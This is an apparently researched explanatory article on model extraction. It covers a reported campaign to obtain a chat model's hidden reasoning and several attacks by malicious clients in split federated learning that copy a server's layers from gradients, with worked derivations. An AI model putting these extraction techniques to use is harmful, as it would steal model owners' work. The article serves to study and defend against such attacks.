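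Whether distillation made much difference to any particular model is disputed. In July, US officials claimed that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling an Anthropic model, which the company denied. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and that some highlighted the model's technical innovations.

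### Answers without the reasoning

Some models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but their providers return only the answer. The hidden reasoning is valuable training material because it shows each step that led to the answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to obtain this text, which OpenAI calls "protected reasoning" and defines as the model's internal record for working through a task.

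According to OpenAI's figures in the Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, the activity began at a low level on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious requests, about four each. OpenAI then found related activity by more than 15,000 users and says it had stopped all of it by 28 July. It attributed a "core cluster" to people associated with Moonshot but was unsure whether a single group was behind all the activity.

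The post says the attempts were not necessarily successful, and Tom's Hardware notes that the post gives no success rate, so the 16,000 requests don't measure how much reasoning leaked. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no technical evidence for blaming people linked to Moonshot and declined to say more for security reasons. CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment, but its article includes no reply. The weakness itself is better documented, because independent researchers had reported related problems and OpenAI confirmed them.

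Even if the reasoning stays hidden, a competitor can train on the final answers, which the provider can't withhold from paying customers.

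## Split federated learning with predictions blocked

In split federated learning, the owner of a network can train it without returning any predictions. The owner can withhold them because the network has no customers yet, whereas a company that sells a model's predictions has to return them. Li and colleagues (2023) asked whether a client could still copy the server's part of the network. They concluded that withholding predictions disables the well-known extraction attacks, but that a client with a modest number of labelled images can often build an accurate copy anyway.

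### What the malicious client knows

The attacker is one of the clients, so it has the exact weights of the client's part of the model. It also knows the server part's architecture and the loss function, but none of the server's weights. It can send any activation with any label, because the server never receives the image and can't check them against it. For each activation, the attacker receives a gradient, but no logits, probabilities or hard label.

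Some of these assumptions favour the attacker. In Knockoff Nets, the attacker knew nothing about the victim's architecture, and a client in a real system might have to guess how the server's layers are arranged, though a client that holds the first six layers of a well-known design could probably guess well. The assumptions about data are more realistic than in most attacks on APIs. An API customer may have no suitable pictures, whereas a client usually takes part because it has labelled examples for the task the network is learning, although it could also be a free-rider without any data.

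*EMGAN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by six of the seven original researchers, keeps these assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. The attacker aims to get an accurate model, and also a surrogate whose decision boundaries are close enough to the victim's to help find images that fool the victim.

### If the server did return its predictions

Li and colleagues tested what would happen if the server answered prediction queries. The victim model was VGG-11, an eleven-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Copycat CNN and Knockoff Nets, using CIFAR-100 images as queries, both succeeded even when N was large. The data-free attack by Truong and colleagues succeeded with five layers on the server and 2 million queries.

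CIFAR-100 pictures favour the attacker because they are closely related to those in CIFAR-10. When Truong and colleagues copied a complete CIFAR-10 classifier, less closely related pictures produced much worse copies. Such pictures would probably also do worse when the server holds a large part of the model.

Copying is easier here than through an ordinary API because the attacker already has some of the victim's layers. The surrogate is the real client part followed by N new layers, and only those need training. Its features up to the cut are exactly the victim's, whereas shared pretraining gave the Knockoff Nets surrogates features that were only similar. *Evaluating Query Efficiency and Accuracy of Transfer Learning-based Model Extraction Attack* (2025) reports a related effect in ordinary federated learning, where starting from an already trained network helped extraction most when the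 attacker made few queries.

The known layers may also explain why the data-free attack needed only 2 million queries, a tenth of the number Truong and colleagues used on a complete CIFAR-10 classifier. But the victim models had different architectures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the known layers.

In the standard set-up of *EMGAN*, five clients share the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and training makes 200 passes through the data. A client with an equal share of 10,000 images would send 2 million activations during training. If the server returned a prediction for each, an attacker could collect 2 million predictions without looking suspicious, because it would send no more activations than any other client. Many of these predictions would be less useful because they would come from a half-trained model. But a query limit strict enough to stop the attacker would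 also stop honest clients from training.

Copycat CNN needs only hard labels to extract a model, so the server has to withhold those as well as the logits and probabilities.

### Why the attacks stop without predictions

Suppose the server keeps only the last layer, and this layer is a logistic regression on the activation $a$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot a + b$$

The client knows $a$, regardless of how many layers produced it. If the server returned $p$, the client could solve for the weights as Tramèr and colleagues did. It could even choose the activations directly, without looking for pictures that produce them.

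Without $p$, the client doesn't know the left-hand side of the equation. A client that sends $m$ activations of $d$ numbers each can still write $m$ equations, but they contain $d + 1$ unknown weights and $m$ unknown probabilities. Each new query adds one equation and one unknown, so there are always $d + 1$ more unknowns than equations.

Distillation fails for a similar reason. The surrogate's probabilities for a picture $x$ are

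$$q = \text{softmax}(S(C(x)))$$

where $C$ is the real client part and $S$ is the attacker's replacement for the server part. As in Knockoff Nets, the training gradient is $q - p$, and the client has no $p$ to subtract. If it uses the surrogate's own probabilities instead, the gradient is $q - q = 0$ and the surrogate learns nothing.

The data-free attacks stop as well, since their surrogates also learn from the victim's answers.

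These failures have a common cause, which Bayes' rule makes precise. Let $\theta$ be the server's weights and $R$ everything the attacker receives in reply to its queries. What the attacker should believe about the weights afterwards is

$$P(\theta \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{P(R)}$$

If the server's weights $\theta$ don't influence the replies $R$, then $P(R \mid \theta) = P(R)$, and the two terms cancel in Bayes' rule. This leaves $P(\theta \mid R) = P(\theta)$, so the attacker learns nothing about the weights from the replies, even with more queries or a better algorithm.

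The argument covers any attack that relies on predictions alone, including future ones. It also explains why *EMGAN* can describe SFL with blocked prediction queries as "immune" to prediction-based attacks without testing them, because the attacker has no predictions to use. But the argument holds only if nothing the attacker receives depends on the server's weights, and a real client receives gradients, which do depend on them. Zhao and colleagues sort extraction attacks in federated learning into those that exploit leaked gradients and those that analyse the model updates participants share, and neither kind needs predictions.

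### Other ways for predictions to get out

A server can reveal its predictions without sending them. Suppose it reports the loss for each example so that clients can follow the progress of training. With the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the label, the client can turn this number back into a probability:

$$p_y = e^{-L}$$

The client can also choose the label. It sends the activation for the photograph of the cat three times, labelled "cat", "dog" and "fox". The server reports losses of 0.408, 1.406 and 2.408, and the client calculates probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. With K classes, K queries give the full list of probabilities if the server's weights barely change between queries. Reporting only the average loss of a batch would not prevent this, because the client could fill a batch with copies of one activation. The protocol of Thapa and colleagues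 doesn't send the loss to clients that share their labels, and an owner who wants to block predictions should not send it either.

Clients also obtain predictions if they keep their labels secret. A patient's diagnosis may be as sensitive as the scan, so Vepakomma and colleagues proposed a U-shaped arrangement for hospitals. The server runs only the middle layers and sends its output back to the client, which runs the last layers, calculates the loss and starts the backward pass. Thapa and colleagues offer the same option for SFL. The server cannot withhold the logits in this arrangement because the client computes them on its own machine.

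The client also sees the input and output of the server's layers, so it can train a surrogate to reproduce that output. The output may contain far more numbers than the class probabilities, which would make each answer more informative. Protecting the labels this way removes the protection that blocked predictions give the server's owner. Li and colleagues' conclusions therefore apply only when clients hand over their labels.

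### What the client part reveals about the rest

Even a client that ignores every gradient has something that depends on the server's weights, namely the client part itself. Its weights $\theta_C$ come from training, and each training step follows the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_C} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \cdot \frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta_C}$$

The first factor is the gradient from the server, which depends on the server's weights and on the example. Over many steps, training shapes the client part to produce activations that the server's layers can easily classify. The clients' parts are averaged every round, so the result also reflects all the clients' data. An attacker with 1,000 pictures therefore receives layers trained on tens of thousands.

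A small example shows how this helps the attacker. Suppose the victim classifies a number as "large" if it is more than 1 away from zero. The client part has two ReLU units, which compute $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$. It sends their sum, $|x|$, to the server, which checks whether the sum exceeds 1.

The attacker has only two labelled numbers, 0.8 ("small") and 1.2 ("large"). A surrogate trained on the raw numbers would place the threshold between them, perhaps at 1, and would classify −3 as small. A surrogate trained on the activations would use the same threshold, but −3 has an activation of 3, so it would correctly classify −3 as large. The attacker has no labelled negative numbers, but the client part already ignores the sign because it was trained jointly with the server.

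### Train-ME: new server layers from the attacker's own data

Li and colleagues used this observation to design an attack called Train-ME (for "model extraction"). The attacker keeps the client part, adds N new layers with random weights in place of the server's, and trains the new layers on its own labelled pictures. The first layers of the resulting surrogate are an exact copy of the victim's, whereas training on correct labels copies nothing from a victim behind an API.

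Train-ME makes no prediction queries and does not use the gradients the server returns. The attacker can follow the protocol like an honest client and train the surrogate afterwards on its own computer, so the server has no unusual traffic to detect.

The table shows the results for VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 when the attacker has 1,000 labelled pictures, or 2% of the training set. The victim's accuracy is 91.89%.

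| Layers the attacker has to train | Surrogate's accuracy | Difference from the victim |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (N = 2) | 92.05% | +0.16 points |
| 5 (N = 5) | 90.82% | −1.07 points |
| 8 (N = 8) | 70.28% | −21.61 points |
| All 11, from scratch | 49.64% | −42.25 points |

At N = 2, the surrogate is as accurate as the victim. Its 0.16-point lead amounts to 16 of the 10,000 test pictures, too few to matter. At N = 5, it is about one point less accurate than the victim, even though the attacker had to train almost half the layers with a fiftieth of the data.

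The surrogate is much worse at N = 8, where the client has far less of the network. In the standard VGG-11 design, the first eight layers are convolutional (each applies the same small sets of weights at every position in the picture) and have about 9.2 million weights in total. The client holds all of these weights at N = 2, about half at N = 5, and 4% at N = 8. Even with 4%, the surrogate's accuracy is more than 20 points higher than with training from scratch.

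The owner can therefore make Train-ME less effective by keeping more layers on the server, but this also makes it easier for the server to reconstruct the clients' pictures.

These figures measure accuracy, but they also set a minimum for fidelity. Two models that are right on 91.89% and 90.82% of the same pictures must both be right on at least 82.71% of them, and they agree whenever both are right. At N = 8, the guaranteed agreement is only 62.17%. Real agreement is probably higher, because the two models share their first layers and are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

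Blocking predictions prevents prediction-based attacks, but it doesn't prevent every way of copying the model. At N = 5, Knockoff Nets has no predictions to learn from, yet a client with 1,000 labelled pictures still gets a model almost as accurate as the owner's, so a competitor that wants a working product would have little need for the predictions.

### How much data the attacker needs

An attacker with far fewer pictures can still do fairly well. *EMGAN* reports Train-ME results for another VGG-11, which had five layers on the server and 90.5% accuracy. The surrogate reached 71.71% accuracy with 50 labelled pictures, 80.78% with 100 and 83.35% with 200. With the client part, 50 pictures (five per class) produced a more accurate surrogate than 1,000 pictures did from scratch in the earlier paper, where accuracy was 49.64%.

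However, the pictures have to cover all the classes. If the attacker has only cats and dogs, the new layers learn to label every picture "cat" or "dog". CIFAR-10's test set has ten equally common classes, so such a surrogate can't be right more than 20% of the time. In a similar experiment in *EMGAN*, each client had pictures from only two classes. The paper's attack, which uses gradients as well as the attacker's data, reached only 19.49% accuracy with 50 pictures, while the victim reached 70.66%. A hospital that treats one group of diseases may have the same difficulty copying a network trained with hospitals that treat others.

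Li and colleagues also found weaker results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. One likely reason is that more classes leave fewer examples for each. A thousand pictures give 100 per class on CIFAR-10 but ten on CIFAR-100. The new layers must also learn finer distinctions, such as telling a maple from an oak rather than a cat from a lorry. Train-ME's success on CIFAR-10 is therefore not a good guide to how it would do against a network with hundreds of classes.

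### How much of the copy comes from the victim

The from-scratch result shows what a network could learn from the attacker's pictures alone, and so how much the attacker gained by taking part. Correia-Silva and colleagues used a similar baseline to measure the value of the victim's labels. For Train-ME, the baseline measures the value of the client part, which adds 41 percentage points at N = 5.

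That figure probably overstates how much the client part helps a real attacker. Someone with 1,000 labelled photographs of animals and vehicles would not normally start from random weights, because they could download a network trained on ImageNet, replace its last layer and train it on the photographs without joining any federation. On CIFAR-10 this would very likely score well above 49.64% and might come close to the Train-ME result.

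A public network is less helpful for data that looks unlike ordinary photographs. The eye-disease results in Knockoff Nets suggest this, since both the victim and the surrogate started from ImageNet and neither did very well. Hospitals and other organizations with unusual data have the most reason to train a network together, and for their data the client part could be an attacker's best starting point. Comparing Train-ME with a pretrained public network on such data would show how much the owner loses by distributing the client part.

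Train-ME still matters, because a more complicated attack is only worth using if it performs better. The researchers renamed it "naiveME" in *SFL MEA*, the code repository for both papers, and kept it as a baseline for their later attack. They describe it as one of the two best performers among the five attacks in the first paper.

### Who has tested this, and whom the blocking protects

The direct experiments are all simulations by a single research group, and no other group appears to have repeated them. According to *EMGAN*, nobody had yet deployed SFL in practice, and all its experiments ran on one graphics card. The argument that prediction-based attacks need predictions doesn't depend on these experiments, but the reported accuracy of Train-ME does, and it may be different for other networks, other kinds of data or clients that don't all have similar examples.

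Much of the other work on model stealing in split learning deals with an attacker on the server. *UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) showed that a server that follows the protocol and knows only the architecture of the client's part of the model can recover the clients' inputs and build a working approximation of that part. The server fits its copy to the activations that the client must send for training. *Model Rake* (2025) proposes a defence against this kind of copying. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) describes extraction in both directions for systems whose participants hold different information about the same people.

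Blocking predictions doesn't protect the clients from such a server. In the version of SFL that Li and colleagues used, the server averages the clients' layers, so it already has their weights and can copy the client part without an attack.

When Train-ME fails because the server keeps most of the layers or the client has no labelled data, the client still receives a gradient for every activation it sends, and it can choose both the activation and the label. The server's owner therefore still needs to know what such a client can do.

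## Rebuilding the server part from training gradients

A client in split federated learning receives no predictions, but the server has to make a prediction to calculate each gradient it sends back. With only two classes, the client can work out the prediction from two gradients.

Suppose the server keeps only the last layer, which is the logistic regression from the earlier example, with $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0.5$, applied to the activation $a$. The gradient of the loss is $(p - 1)w$ for the label "positive" and $pw$ for the label "negative". The client sends the activation (0, 0) once with each label.

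| Label sent | Gradient returned |
|---|---|
| Positive | (−0.755, 0.378) |
| Negative | (1.245, −0.622) |

Subtracting the top row from the bottom row gives (2.000, −1.000), which is $w$. The bottom gradient is 1.649 times as long as the top one. This ratio equals $p/(1-p)$, and its logarithm, 0.500, is the log-odds at (0, 0), which is $b$. Two gradient queries therefore recover the whole layer. Solving for it from predictions took three queries. If the activation had a thousand numbers, predictions would require 1,001 queries, but two gradients would still be enough.

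*Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (2021) shows that returned gradients can reveal what one side of a split network wants to hide. One party holds private labels and returns gradients to the other. Gradients for examples of the same class point in similar directions, which reveals the classes. When positive examples are rare, the model gives them low probabilities, so their gradients are also longer than those of negative examples. Gradient length alone separated the two classes with a score above 0.9 throughout training, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A client trying to copy the model chooses the labels itself, so it can use the gradients to find the prediction instead.

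### Solving for the probabilities

With more classes, the client needs one gradient per class. Let $e_c$ be the one-hot label for class $c$, a list with a 1 in position $c$ and zeros elsewhere. As the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) also derives, the gradient of the loss at the logits is $p - e_c$, just as for a Knockoff Nets surrogate with a hard label. To get from the logits back to the activation, the server multiplies by the derivative of the logits with respect to the activation. This derivative is a matrix $J$ with one row per class, and each row shows how fast that class's logit rises with each number in the activation. The server therefore returns

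$$g_c = J^\top (p - e_c)$$

The client knows neither $J$ nor $p$. But suppose it sends the same activation with every label in turn, multiplies each gradient by the probability of its label, and adds up the results:

$$\sum_c p_c\, g_c = J^\top \Big(p \sum_c p_c - \sum_c p_c\, e_c\Big) = J^\top (p - p) = 0$$

The probabilities are therefore a set of weights that add up to one and make the gradients cancel. If only one set of weights does this, the client can find the probabilities by solving linear equations.

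Suppose the server's only layer computes the logits $a_1$, $a_2$ and 0, and the client sends the activation (1.946, 0.693). The exponentials of the logits are 7, 2 and 1, so the hidden probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The client sends the activation three times, once with each label, and receives

$$g_1 = (-0.3,\ 0.2), \qquad g_2 = (0.7,\ -0.8), \qquad g_3 = (0.7,\ 0.2)$$

It then looks for weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ with

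$$-0.3w_1 + 0.7w_2 + 0.7w_3 = 0$$
$$0.2w_1 - 0.8w_2 + 0.2w_3 = 0$$
$$w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1$$

Replacing $w_2 + w_3$ by $1 - w_1$ turns the top equation into $0.7 - w_1 = 0$. Replacing $w_1 + w_3$ by $1 - w_2$ turns the middle one into $0.2 - w_2 = 0$. The weights are therefore 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which is the prediction the server withheld.

The method works only under four conditions:

- The server's weights must stay the same for all the queries. A client can arrange this by putting copies of the activation with different labels into one batch, because the server updates its weights only after calculating the batch's gradients.
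- Each gradient must be exact and belong to a single example. Dividing them all by the batch size does no harm, since a common factor cancels. Added noise would distort the answer. So would batch normalization in the server part, a common technique that makes each example's output depend on the rest of its batch.
- The client must be free to choose the labels. The server can't check them against the picture, but it could notice identical activations with contradictory labels.
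- The differences between one of the gradients and each of the others must be linearly independent. If two classes always produced the same gradient, for example, the client could find only their combined probability.

An image classifier with ten classes is unlikely to violate the last condition, because its activations contain thousands of numbers. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden width of 4,096 would violate it, because at most 4,096 of the differences could be independent.

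The mathematics behind the method has been published before. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) derives the same gradient with the opposite sign. *Towards Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversary with Zeroth-Order Natural Gradient Descent* (2020) states the cancellation as a lemma that the expected gradient of the log-probability is zero, and uses it to find images that fool a classifier. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026) separates $J^\top p$ from the part that depends on the label, to discover a client's hidden label when the model is known. None of them uses the cancellation to recover a hidden prediction, and apparently no published extraction attack does either. The method is therefore only a derivation, and nobody has shown that it works against a real split network.

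If it does work, a client could also get predictions from a server that answers gradient queries, though it would need more queries than if the server returned predictions directly. A full list of probabilities for one picture would take 10 gradient queries on CIFAR-10, 100 on CIFAR-100 and 1,000 on ImageNet. With 100,000 queries, a client could obtain probabilities for 10,000 pictures on CIFAR-10 and train a surrogate on them as in Knockoff Nets. Withholding predictions would then make a split network immune to prediction-based attacks only if clients did not calculate the probabilities from the gradients.

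### Recovering the server's weights exactly

The gradients also contain information about the weights. In the three-class example, $g_2 - g_1$ is (1, −1), which matches the coefficients of $a_1 - a_2$, the difference between the first two logits. In general, subtracting two gradients for the same activation removes $p$ and leaves the difference between two rows of $J$. If the server has only one layer, $J$ is its weight matrix, so pairing one activation with every label gives the differences between all its rows. For a given activation, the softmax output depends on the weights only through these differences, because adding the same numbers to every row changes all the logits equally.

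Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, studied what an attacker could learn from gradients when a service returns them to explain its decisions. The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so one query is enough. For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, they proved that an attacker can recover an equivalent network in two steps:

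1. Search along a line through the input space for places where the gradient changes. The gradient is constant until a unit switches on or off, and the size of the jump gives that unit's weights, except for their sign.
2. Ask for the network's output at selected inputs, and solve a set of linear equations for the signs.

With gradients, the number of queries an attacker needs grows roughly as $h \log h$ for $h$ hidden units, regardless of input size. With outputs alone, it is proportional to $h$ times the input size, because each output gives one number while a gradient gives one for every input coordinate.

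Li and colleagues took this result as evidence that gradients alone can recover no more than one layer exactly, because the second step needs outputs and the server returns none. But that step could use the log-odds between two classes, which the client can calculate once it has recovered the probabilities, so in principle the attack could also recover a server part with two layers. Milli and colleagues assumed that the network has no bias terms and that its hidden units' weights are linearly independent, which may not both be true of a trained network. They left extending the proof to deeper networks as an open question.

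### Pictures made to fit a label

Li and colleagues instead designed attacks that produce approximate copies. Like Train-ME, each attack trains new server layers behind the real client part. They tested the attacks mainly on fine-tuning, in which the owner adapts an already trained network to new data. During fine-tuning, the server's weights are frozen or change very slowly, so the same query keeps returning nearly the same gradient.

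Craft-ME needs no data. It chooses a label and looks for a picture to match:

1. Start with random noise and choose a class, such as "cat".
2. Run the noise through the client part, send the activation with the label "cat", and receive the gradient.
3. Continue the backward calculation through the client part to find out how each pixel affects the loss, and change the pixels to reduce it.
4. Repeat for a number of steps, then store the picture with its label.
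5. Do the same for the other classes, and train the new server layers on the stored pairs.

The server never returns the loss, but the attacker can use the gradient to change the picture so that the loss falls. By the end, the victim should give "cat" a high probability, even if the picture doesn't look like a cat to a person. The attacker then knows the victim's hard label for that picture without having requested it.

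GAN-ME replaces the search for individual pictures with a generator that takes a class label and random numbers. For each generated picture, the attacker makes a gradient query with the chosen label and uses the returned gradient to adjust the generator's weights to reduce the loss. After the victim's training ends, the attacker uses the generator to produce labelled pictures for training the new server layers.

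GAN-ME adapts the attack by Truong and colleagues, who trained a generator to produce pictures on which the victim and surrogate disagreed. That requires the victim's predictions. GAN-ME instead trains its generator to produce pictures that the victim confidently assigns to a given class. Although it is named after generative adversarial networks, GAN-ME doesn't set two networks against each other. Without that competition, training no longer pushes the generator to find new kinds of picture, and it tended to produce nearly identical ones for each class. Li and colleagues added a training term that encourages variety.

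*MEGEX* (2021) presents a data-free attack on models that return a prediction along with a gradient as an explanation. The surrogate learns from the predictions, while the exact gradients make it easier to train the generator. With 20 million queries, a CIFAR-10 surrogate reached 92.3% accuracy, against 80.6% for an earlier method without the gradients. GAN-ME has the gradients but not the predictions, so its surrogate can learn only from images meant to be easy for the victim to classify.

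### Copying the gradients themselves

GM-ME, short for gradient matching, uses real pictures from a related collection, such as CIFAR-100. The attacker sends each picture's activation with several different labels and trains the surrogate to produce the same gradients as the victim. If $C$ is the client part, $V$ the server part and $S$ the attacker's replacement, the loss for a picture $x$ with label $y$ is

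$$L_{GM} = \left\lVert \nabla_x L(S(C(x)), y) - \nabla_x L(V(C(x)), y) \right\rVert^2$$

The labels don't have to be correct. They only determine which gradient the two models must agree on.

Milli and colleagues had used gradient matching with much greater freedom, on models that return gradients of their outputs. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations, reports that the attack needed only 10 gradient queries to copy a small classifier of handwritten digits with 95% accuracy, while an attack using labels needed 1,000. The survey concludes that a service can hide its weights and still reveal almost as much through its gradients. It does not cover gradients exchanged during joint training, but the conclusion seems to apply to them too.

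In theory, a surrogate that matches the victim's gradients should also match its predictions. If the gradients match for every label of an activation, the same weighting of the labels makes both models' gradients cancel, so the two models have the same probabilities under the conditions above. In practice, it is hard to find server weights that produce matching gradients. The gradients depend on which ReLU units are on, and a small change to the surrogate's weights usually doesn't turn any units on or off, so training gets little guidance on which units to switch. This problem probably gets worse with more layers.

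### Soft labels without predictions

SoftTrain-ME is for an attacker who has some of the victim's training pictures. It works like Train-ME but uses the gradients to replace the correct labels with soft ones, to try to recover some of the extra information a prediction would contain.

The method comes from Gu, Wu and Tresp (2020), in *Introspective Learning by Distilling Knowledge from Online Self-explanation*, who wanted to improve a network's training without a second network to learn from. They compare the network's explanations for different classes and treat classes with similar explanations as similar. In SoftTrain-ME, the returned gradients play the part of the explanations. The original formula gives the true class $c$ a fixed share $\alpha$, often 0.9, and divides the rest among the other classes $k$:

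$$q_k = (1 - \alpha)\,\frac{\cos(g_k, g_c) + 1}{\sum_{m \neq c} \big(\cos(g_m, g_c) + 1\big)}$$

The cosine is 1 for gradients that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones.

With the gradients from the three-class example and class 1 as the true class, the cosines are −0.965 for class 2 and −0.648 for class 3. The formula then gives the soft label (0.900, 0.009, 0.091), while the victim's probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). It ranks class 3 above class 2, which reverses the victim's order. Solving the equations with the same three gradients gives the exact probabilities. Activations with thousands of numbers may give better similarities, but the formula still doesn't calculate the prediction.

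Rough soft labels can help a little even if they rank the incorrect classes in the wrong order. Gu and colleagues trained a small CIFAR-10 network on correct labels and got 86.86% accuracy. Training it on a larger network's probabilities raised this to 88.48%. When they shuffled the probabilities of the incorrect classes, accuracy was still 87.73%, so over half of the gain didn't depend on knowing which classes were similar. Soft labels made from the network's own explanations improved two other networks by less than one percentage point.

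### How well the attacks work when the server's weights stay fixed

The victim in the main experiment was the VGG-11 from the Train-ME tests. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.89%. The table shows the surrogates' accuracy after 100,000 gradient queries.

| Attack | Attacker's data | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft-ME | None (random noise) | 91.64% | 83.46% | 35.48% |
| GAN-ME | None (random noise) | 91.86% | 84.93% | 18.82% |
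| GM-ME | Related pictures | 92.02% | 80.28% | 12.45% |
| SoftTrain-ME | 1,000 training pictures | 91.99% | 90.48% | 71.32% |

With two layers on the server, every attack produced a surrogate about as accurate as the victim, including the attacks that used no real pictures. With five, the attacks without real pictures lost seven to eight points of accuracy, while GM-ME, which had real pictures, lost more than eleven. With eight, GM-ME did little better than the 10% expected from guessing.

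A likely reason is that when N is small, the client part's activations already separate the classes fairly well, so almost any confident examples are enough for the new layers to learn how to divide them. At N = 8, the new layers also have to learn to recognize shapes and textures. Noise adjusted until the victim labels it "cat" may have few of the features the victim uses to recognize real cats.

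The gradients contribute little to SoftTrain-ME's much better results. With the same 1,000 pictures and no gradients, Train-ME reached 90.82% accuracy at N = 5 and 70.28% at N = 8. The soft labels lowered accuracy by 0.34 points at N = 5 and raised it by 1.04 points at N = 8. Li and colleagues present their attacks as showing what malicious clients can do by querying gradients, and report over 90% accuracy at N = 5. But only SoftTrain-ME and Train-ME reached 90% there, and Train-ME, which did better, doesn't use gradients.

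Craft-ME and GAN-ME give better evidence for the value of gradients, because a client with only noise could not train useful server layers without them. But in the later tests on a similar victim, Train-ME reached 83.35% at N = 5 with 200 labelled pictures, about the same as Craft-ME with 100,000 queries. Gradient queries would matter most to a free-rider, or to a client whose data lacks some of the classes.

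A limit of 100,000 queries would affect the four attacks differently. Craft-ME makes one query for every change to a picture, so if each picture took 50 steps, it could produce 2,000 pictures. GAN-ME needs queries only to train the generator, which can then produce any number of pictures without more queries. GM-ME could cover 10,000 pictures if it queried each one with all ten labels. SoftTrain-ME has 1,000 pictures and ten labels, so it can make only 10,000 different queries, and repeating them would add almost nothing if the server's weights are frozen.

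None of these numbers would stand out in ordinary training, where an honest client may send 2 million activations. A server could more easily spot queries with unusual content, such as one activation sent with ten labels.

Keeping eight layers on the server defeats the attacks that use no data, but Li and colleagues don't consider this a good solution because the server might reconstruct the clients' pictures. They report that existing protections against such reconstruction are unsatisfactory when the client part of a VGG-11 has fewer than three layers. At N = 8 the client part has exactly three, which is close to that limit.

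### When the server's weights keep changing

A network trained from scratch is harder to copy through gradients because it changes while the attacker queries it. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten clients, each holding 5,000 training pictures.

| Attack | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craft-ME | 85.99% | 35.58% | 15.34% |
| GAN-ME | 85.99% | 40.03% | 17.49% |
| GM-ME | 53.06% | 12.13% | 10.88% |
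| SoftTrain-ME | 90.31% | 87.02% | 56.78% |

At N = 5, Craft-ME lost 48 percentage points compared with fine-tuning, GAN-ME lost 45 and GM-ME lost 68. In a later test with five clients, Li and colleagues got 45.45% with GAN-ME, far below the 84.93% from fine-tuning. They also sent the same query at different stages of training and found that the mean and spread of the returned gradient changed drastically.

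Craft-ME performs worse because its stored pictures become outdated. A half-trained server may confidently label a pattern "cat" and the finished one may label it "dog", but the attacker's collection still has the old label. GAN-ME can keep adjusting its generator to the current server, which may explain its small advantage at N = 5. GM-ME has to match exact gradients, and gradients from different stages of training come from different models, so no single surrogate can match them all.

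Using outdated gradients can be worse than using none. At N = 8, SoftTrain-ME's surrogate reached 56.78%, while training all eleven layers from scratch on the same 5,000 pictures, without the client part or the gradients, gave 72.63%. Train-ME gave 78.64%. At N = 5, SoftTrain-ME was 2.84 points behind Train-ME, a much larger gap than in fine-tuning.

Recovering the probabilities from gradients might be less sensitive to these changes, because all the queries for one activation can go into the same batch. The prediction would be exact for the server's weights at that moment. Most predictions from early in training would be of little use, but a client could wait for the last few passes, when the weights usually change slowly. With 10,000 activations per pass and ten classes, it could collect 1,000 predictions in each pass without sending more than its normal share.

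Such queries could also damage the model the attacker wants to copy. When the client sends an activation with all ten labels, at least nine are wrong, and the server trains on them along with the honest clients' examples. If the server part is frozen during fine-tuning, the false labels would not change its weights and every query would reach the same model, so a test of the calculation would be most likely to succeed in that setting.

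## Extraction while the model is being trained, and the defences

In *EMGAN*, Li and colleagues redesigned GAN-ME for a server whose weights keep changing, by training the surrogate at the same time as the victim. On CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of a surrogate trained without real pictures from about 45.5% to 81.25%. With 50 labelled training pictures, the surrogate reached 83.65%, compared with 71.71% for Train-ME. The victim's accuracy was about 90%.

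The victim was a VGG-11 with six client layers (N = 5), and one of the five clients was the attacker. The other four shared the remaining training pictures equally, about 12,500 each. The reported accuracy is the surrogate's at the end of training, because an attacker without test pictures couldn't tell which version was best. The 2023 paper reported the best accuracy during training, which is less realistic.

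### Training the surrogate from the first pass

In the 2023 tests, the attackers without training data waited until pass 160 of 200 to start, when the server's weights changed more slowly. Li and colleagues found that starting at pass 120 gave worse copies. GAN-ME trained its surrogate only after the victim had finished training, using pictures from the generator's final state.

EMGAN starts immediately. In each training step, an attacker without data does the following:

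1. Choose labels at random and generate a picture for each.
2. Run the pictures through the current client part to get activations.
3. Train the surrogate's five layers to assign the chosen labels to these activations.
4. Send the same activations and labels to the server and receive the gradients.
5. Continue the backward calculation through the client part into the generator, and adjust the generator's weights to lower the victim's loss.

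After the last pass, the attacker puts the surrogate's layers behind the finished client part. EMGAN's early pictures become outdated, as Craft-ME's did, but its surrogate keeps training on new ones and can correct what it learned before.

In *EMGAN*, Li and colleagues found that the surrogate learned more slowly from a changing server than from a fixed one, but ended up more accurate. When they delayed the surrogate's training by 50, 100 or 150 passes, its accuracy rose steeply at first and then levelled off below that of a surrogate trained from the start. They think a changing server leads the generator to produce more varied pictures, and that the early ones are easier to learn from. A late start also leaves fewer training steps, so the delay results alone don't prove this. A changing network is also not necessarily easier to copy, since GAN-ME reached 84.93% on a fixed one in the 2023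 tests, compared with EMGAN's 81.25%.

### Ten generators and blended pictures

GAN-ME produced nearly identical pictures. To avoid this, EMGAN uses ten generators with different random starting weights and switches to the next one at every step, which made pictures with the same label differ more from one another.

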